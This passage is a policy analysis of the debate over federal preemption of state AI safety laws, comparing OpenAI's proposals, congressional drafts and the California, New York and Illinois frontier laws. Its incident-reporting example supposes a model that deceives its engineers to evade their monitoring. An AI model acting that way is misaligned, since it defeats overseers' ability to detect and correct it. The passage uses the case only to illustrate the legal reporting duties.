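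The Institute for Security and Technology pointed out in a critique that this makes the strength of the requirement depend on CAISI's budget. If CAISI were understaffed, it would miss deadlines, and developers would release models that had not been evaluated. Eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic published its own, which proposed letting the government block or reverse a deployment that fails its tests.

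After listing the duties, OpenAI wrote that once the federal framework was in place, policymakers should "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still legislate "in areas beyond frontier safety", and OpenAI gave the examples of youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education and literacy. Unlike the exemption OpenAI wanted in March 2025, this preemption would cover every developer, not only those that volunteered. It would also displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, the laws OpenAI wanted Congress to build on.

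The clause defines what it preempts by risk rather than by type of rule, so states could not go further than federal law on those risks, even where federal law is weak. For example, a state might give its attorney general the power to halt the release of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. That law would be preempted because it deals with the same risk, even though Congress would not have created any such power under the blueprint.

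Another problem is that the country could lose its state rules before the federal ones work. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, many of the federal duties rely on evaluation methods, metrics and certified assessors that do not exist yet, whereas Congress can preempt state laws immediately. OpenAI's phrase about having the framework "in place" might address this, but it could mean either that Congress has passed the framework or that CAISI can run it. A statute could settle the matter by keeping state laws in force until CAISI begins its mandatory evaluations.

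### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

Two days after OpenAI published the blueprint, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Unlike earlier attempts, it offered federal safety requirements in exchange for preemption. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks and would face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on the use or deployment of AI would remain in force.

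Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". In *Congress Should Do Something*, legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety anyone had introduced, mainly because it would let federal officials write detailed rules for audits and safety frameworks. Illinois law, for instance, requires audits but lets developers choose and pay their auditors and does little to stop them from picking lenient ones. Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of its preemption clause.

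Bullock doubted that a court would share some commentators' view that the clause would displace only state frontier safety laws. No existing preemption statute uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so judges would probably look to cases about similar wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs. Federal law prevented states from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the ban had that effect even though it was written as a rule about sales. By the same reasoning, a state law about deployed chatbots could count as regulating development if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

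The draft also defined development broadly, to include choosing training objectives, fine-tuning and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Bullock therefore expected the clause to displace parts of Texas's AI law on child sexual abuse material, California's AB 2013 on training data and Colorado's new AI law, and possibly state laws on child safety in chatbots. Trahan's office partly confirmed this reading in an accompanying document, where it said the draft would displace AB 2013, part of a California law on watermarking and the three frontier safety laws.

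Bullock was more worried about laws that states had not yet written. The clause would have lasted three years, much less than the ten the House approved in 2025, but it would have covered 2027 to 2029, when he expected AI to become more dangerous and legislatures more willing to act. Congress might not update its framework in that time, since it passes such laws far less readily than states do. He said he would accept a "one-to-one" trade, in which federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports replace only state rules on those subjects.

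The sponsors moved towards this in July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader draft. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors and rules for those who deploy or use AI. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The preemption had become narrower but perhaps also permanent, since the summary mentions no three-year limit.

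The FRONTIER Act would preempt less than OpenAI's blueprint. It covers three kinds of state rule rather than every rule about frontier risks, so a state power to halt a dangerous model would probably survive. The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for a renewable 90 days on a full one. OpenAI had not proposed any such federal power.

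Lehane first responded to the narrower bill in July, before its sponsors had introduced it. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) called their draft "a productive step forward" and said that many of its provisions deserved support, but he did not comment on the three-year clause. He also urged states to keep to the elements their laws already shared, and warned that going further risked "policy creep" and a patchwork of laws.

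### The September statement

By September, Lehane wanted both Congress and the states to do more. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wrote that until Congress acted, states should "fill the vacuum and raise the bar", and that making their laws match "does not mean freezing requirements in place".

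Lehane endorsed four California bills that had passed the legislature and were awaiting Newsom's decision. SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would regulate AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children who use companion chatbots. AB 1864 would require gene synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards, as a safeguard against biological weapons. Lehane acknowledged that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities.

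Lehane did not ask for preemption in the September text. He did not use the word, and he did not mention a patchwork of state laws or China, OpenAI's main arguments in 2025. He wrote only that matching state laws can create a baseline "that Congress can ultimately codify". Congress could codify a baseline as a floor and let states go further, or as a ceiling that states could not exceed. But he also cited the June blueprint, which includes a request for preemption, as OpenAI's path to a federal framework. The omission is better read as a change of emphasis than as a withdrawal of that request.

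OpenAI's position had changed a great deal since March 2025, when it wanted a voluntary partnership and cited SB 1047 as the kind of state law from which companies needed protection. It now wanted binding duties and compulsory testing, and it supported milder state laws on the same risks. It also had an answer to Obernolte's complaint about preempting something with nothing. But it still wanted federal law to eventually displace state rules on frontier safety, and it now treated state laws as a step towards that goal.

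Lehane attributed the change to advances in AI, and events in Washington lend this some support. Bullock describes a marked shift there after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. But OpenAI had begun working with the states before then, after Congress had twice failed to block state AI laws. New capabilities may explain why OpenAI came to accept stricter rules, but its decision to pursue them in state legislatures looks more like a response to defeat in Congress.

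### Congress after the midterms

On 15 September, Lehane told lawmakers at a round table in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, though the blueprint had already proposed one in June. The bill had three sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), but it made little progress. Two days after the round table, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

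*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Democrats won control of both chambers in November, starting in January 2027. It predicts that the patchwork of state laws will continue but that a federal standard is possible. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill that called for "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect people more than the federal act would stand and weaker ones would be overridden. Broadband Breakfast notes that someone would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. That could be difficult when, for example, a state law is stricter about audits but looser about reporting incidents.

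A federal floor would reverse the part of OpenAI's plan that had stayed the same since 2025. California could keep SB 53 and add to it, and other states could also go beyond the federal minimum. OpenAI gave its support in September, before Trahan's change, so that support does not show whether it would accept a federal law that lets states go further.

Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI bill from the new Congress will have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of each chamber to override. Trump has spent a year trying to remove state rules, so he has little reason to sign a federal floor that states could exceed. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to give him the ceiling he wants, which would block stricter state rules. The state laws may well remain in force through 2028.

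## Whether a patchwork of state laws is a real problem

If state AI laws stay in force through 2028, AI companies will have to comply with several of them at once. OpenAI and other supporters of preemption have argued since 2025 that this slows American AI development. Their argument is stronger for state laws on hiring and chatbots, which differ in ways that can force a company to change its product, than for the three frontier safety laws. Those three are so alike that one compliance programme can satisfy most of their requirements.

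### The case for a national rule

A developer trains a model once and sells it nationwide, so it has good reason to follow the strictest rule set by any state whose market is too large to abandon. Republicans complain that this lets Democrats in California and Colorado dictate a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *An Analysis of 2025 State AI Laws & Federal Preemption* (2025). Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours preemption, told the House Judiciary Committee that the Constitution gives Congress the lead on interstate commerce so that it can remove such state barriers. He asked lawmakers to stop "parochial AI mandates" from reaching beyond the states that pass them.

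Thierer noted that courts can sometimes strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce, but companies can't count on it. In 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states.

The complaint that California sets rules for other states is about who gets to decide, since Texans did not elect California's legislature. It fits poorly with the complaint about fragmentation, because if every company follows California's rule everywhere, each company faces one rule instead of fifty. Fragmentation is a problem only when state rules conflict or when each new state adds another duty.

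Small companies have a stronger case that they are harmed, because compliance is largely a fixed cost. If, for example, compliance cost $2 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 0.4 percent of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend 20 percent. This argument applies only to laws that cover start-ups, and the frontier safety laws mostly do not.

None of the three frontier laws requires state officials to test a model, so OpenAI's point that states lack the secret information and specialist staff to test frontier models has little bearing on them. Illinois will leave the checking to private auditors.

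The auditors need expertise. WTTW's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that state senator John Curran, a Republican, complained in committee that nothing in the Illinois bill would prevent "my next-door neighbor" from being an auditor. Legislators added qualifications for auditors, and Curran became a co-sponsor. But a representative of TechNet, the industry association, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. That is a good argument for federal standards, but CAISI could write them for Illinois auditors to use without Congress overriding any state law.

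The last argument is about China. In Bloomberg Government, Roberts warned that a "fragmented patchwork" of restrictive state laws could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Federal rules would also bind American companies more easily than Chinese ones, so the warning is persuasive only if state laws cost American developers enough to slow them.

### The case for state rules

Congress has passed no general AI law, so blocking state rules would have left many risks with no specific rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument in a June 2025 op-ed, quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. He called the ten-year moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", because AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. Without a clear federal plan, he wrote, there would be "no ability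 for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". His objection to a moratorium that puts nothing in place of state law has much less force against a federal statute with strong safety requirements of its own.

States can also copy and correct one another. New York's original RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and the version she signed in March 2026 closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, no longer contains the ban. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois then adopted the same deadline and added a yearly audit. OpenAI proposed audits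 for the whole country four days after the Illinois legislature passed its audit requirement.

Defenders of state power value letting states experiment with policy, but experimentation doesn't always produce stricter rules. New York, for example, gave up its strongest safeguard to match California.

Nathan Calvin of Encode AI also argues that states' power to regulate gives developers a reason to negotiate over federal rules, which a moratorium would remove. OpenAI's conduct fits this argument, since the company proposed binding federal duties only after California and New York had passed frontier AI laws.

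Supporters of state rules also point out that large companies already comply with differing state laws, such as those on data privacy. OpenAI has conceded that large firms can bear such costs.

State legislators accept part of the patchwork argument when it comes to their own cities. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) overrides new city and county rules on catastrophic risks from frontier developers, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets only the state regulate frontier models. But both acts also set statewide rules, while the 2025 moratorium included no federal rules to replace the state laws it would have blocked.

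### How many laws there are

Supporters of preemption usually count bills, most of which never pass. OpenAI cited 781 pending bills in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported a count of 741 from the R Street Institute, a think tank, and noted that many overlapped. In 2025, state lawmakers introduced 1,208 AI bills and enacted 144, or about 12 percent, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. In 2024, they introduced 634 and enacted 99.

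Most of the enacted laws put no duties on AI companies. MultiState found that only 26 of the 136 laws enacted by late November 2025 contained a mandate for private developers or for deployers, the businesses that use AI systems. The other 110 regulated government use of AI, regulated the creation and distribution of deepfakes, or, like budget items for AI education in schools, contained no mandate at all. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) cited a narrower count of bills that apply generally to private organisations, which found 56 in July 2025, six of which had passed.

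In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) sorted 276 state laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Of these, 82 in 38 states dealt with deepfakes. Another 24 in 13 states covered automated decisions in areas such as hiring, housing, insurance and health care. Ten laws in eight states regulated chatbots, and three of those states (California, Texas and New Hampshire) had specific protections for children. Only California and New York had passed frontier safety laws by then.

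Hayden found that only 33 of the 276 laws, from 12 states, specifically regulated developers or deployers, and concluded that this "hardly constitutes" a dangerous patchwork. The count refutes the idea that AI companies face a thousand state laws. It is a weaker measure of the burden, since one demanding law in California could cost a developer more than dozens of deepfake laws elsewhere.

The numbers kept growing in 2026. By 20 March, lawmakers in 44 states and the District of Columbia had introduced over 800 AI bills, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). IAPP (2026) reported that broad laws covering every industry had become rarer as states turned to specific harms. Chatbots drew the most attention. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, counts close to 100 chatbot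 bills in 34 states. At least a dozen became law, more than Hayden found in the previous three years combined.

However, fewer states were passing AI laws. By mid-2026, 29 states had enacted at least one that year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. Tech Policy Press (2026) suggests that federal preemption efforts may have discouraged some states, though the legislatures of ten states without new laws were still in session.

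The moratorium would have reached well beyond the few dozen laws that bind AI companies. Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigned against the moratorium, counted at least 200 laws that it would have blocked, including deepfake bans and rules for self-driving vehicles. Public Citizen's *List of State AI and Tech Protections Impacted by Cruz Moratorium* also includes a North Dakota law that requires a human to review health insurers' decisions on whether to approve treatment in advance. Public Citizen read the moratorium broadly, and courts might have spared some of these laws. But few of them have much to do with the cost of developing a model.

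### What the laws cost

Advocates of preemption, including OpenAI, have offered little evidence of what state laws cost companies. Roberts, in Bloomberg Government, mentioned a "$227 million industry in AI governance" that preemption could eliminate. That is a small sum for a whole industry, less than half the annual revenue at which a single company can count as a large developer under the frontier laws. It also doesn't measure the cost of state laws, because companies buy governance services for other reasons, such as complying with European rules or reassuring customers.

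Law firms' advice can make the burden sound larger than the statutes suggest. Epstein Becker Green (2026) tells companies to plan for "50 different regulatory frameworks", but Hayden found laws aimed at developers or deployers in only 12 states. For frontier safety, comparing the statutes better shows how much extra work their differences create.

### One incident under three frontier laws

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, engineers at a large developer discover that one of its models has been deceiving them to get around their monitoring. The model did this outside testing and in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, but nobody has been hurt. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all define this as a "critical safety incident". They also define catastrophic risk the same way, as involving a single incident that kills or seriously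 injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, some duties from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations in training | Same | Same |
| Large developers | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
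| Deadline if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

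The developer has until 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March to report the incident in New York and Illinois, and until 16 March in California. A report filed by the earlier deadline would be on time in all three states. The reporting period may start sooner in New York and Illinois, where a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start it. Each state requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and its reporting form will also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer could therefore write one report and send it to four offices: California's emergency services office, a new office in New York's financial services department, and the emergency management agency and attorney general in Illinois.

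If the developer failed to report at all, it could owe up to $1 million in each state for a first violation, or $3 million in total. A developer with earlier violations in New York and Illinois could owe up to $7 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, these penalties would be 0.6 and 1.4 percent of revenue. Only the state attorneys general can sue for these penalties.

A developer could also use one safety framework for all three states. The statutes list the same ten topics, including how the developer assesses dangerous capabilities, secures its model weights and responds to incidents. New York requires a description "in detail", so a document written for New York should also satisfy California. Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, and by then the developer would already have published one.

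The main difference is that the Illinois General Assembly's text requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and publish a redacted copy of the report. The audit covers the framework and transparency duties, so it would not check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline in 2027. Illinois and New York also require disclosure statements on ownership and contacts, on different schedules, and charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. California and Illinois require a channel for anonymous whistleblowers, while New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

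None of these duties contradicts another state's law, so a developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each duty. Some lawyers call the result a "common state-level regulatory model" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), while others call it an "emerging patchwork" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The first description fits the laws' texts better, though a developer still has to deal with three sets of officials, who may interpret the same words differently.

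These laws place little burden on small companies. A start-up that has never trained a model above the computing threshold has no duties under them. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish basic information about its models, but the main penalties apply only to large developers.

None of the three state laws would have required an incident report if thieves had copied the model's weights on 1 March without anyone being hurt. The text of the FRONTIER Act published by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) counts such a theft as a critical safety incident whether or not it causes injury. A federal law could improve on the state laws in this respect by setting a floor that states could still exceed.

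The states have provided a way to reduce duplication without preemption. California and New York may designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is substantially equivalent to their own or stricter, and a developer that follows it satisfies the state's reporting rules. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole act if the standard includes equivalent audits. This is a stricter version of what Lehane asked of Governor Newsom in August 2025.

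Uniformity is therefore a weak reason to preempt current frontier safety laws. Supporters of preemption have a better argument about future laws. New York and Illinois both went further than California, and New York's new office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. A fourth state could require something that another forbids. So far, though, the added requirements have meant more paperwork and an audit for a handful of rich companies. Preemption would spare those companies further state requirements, but it would also stop states from trying safeguards that Congress has not yet considered.

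### Hiring and chatbots

Laws on automated decisions are less uniform, and they affect many more businesses. Hayden describes several approaches. Colorado's 2024 act, as first passed, required developers and deployers to guard against discrimination, and required deployers to assess the impact of their systems. Connecticut and Minnesota let consumers opt out of some automated profiling. Illinois prohibits employers from using predictive software that discriminates by race, including indirectly through applicants' zip codes. A software company cannot comply with all of these laws by sending the same report to several offices. It may have to build an opt-out into one product and test another for hidden proxies for race. Its customers may include small employers with no compliance staff.

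A state law can also cost companies money before it takes effect. Colorado's legislature delayed enforcement of its AI act until June 2026, then replaced the act a month before that date. Companies that had prepared for the original rules had spent money on a law that never applied. But the state corrected its law before anyone had to comply with it, while Congress has yet to pass a comparable law.

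Chatbot laws can conflict more sharply. Utah allows mental health chatbots if they disclose that they are not human and clearly mark advertisements. Illinois forbids AI from conducting therapy and requires a licensed professional to provide it. A chatbot that is legal in Utah can therefore be illegal in Illinois, whatever it discloses. The company must either block the service for users in Illinois or withdraw it everywhere, in which case Illinois's law would also determine what people in Utah can use.

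A company can change what a chatbot does based on the user's location, so it can often block a service in one state. Training a frontier model differently for each state is much harder. Rules on how developers build and secure their models are therefore, in principle, the best candidates for a single national standard, while states have more room to differ over how people use the models. But states have already made their frontier rules nearly uniform, and the differences that cause companies the most trouble are in the laws on use. Preemption limited to frontier safety would leave those differences in place.
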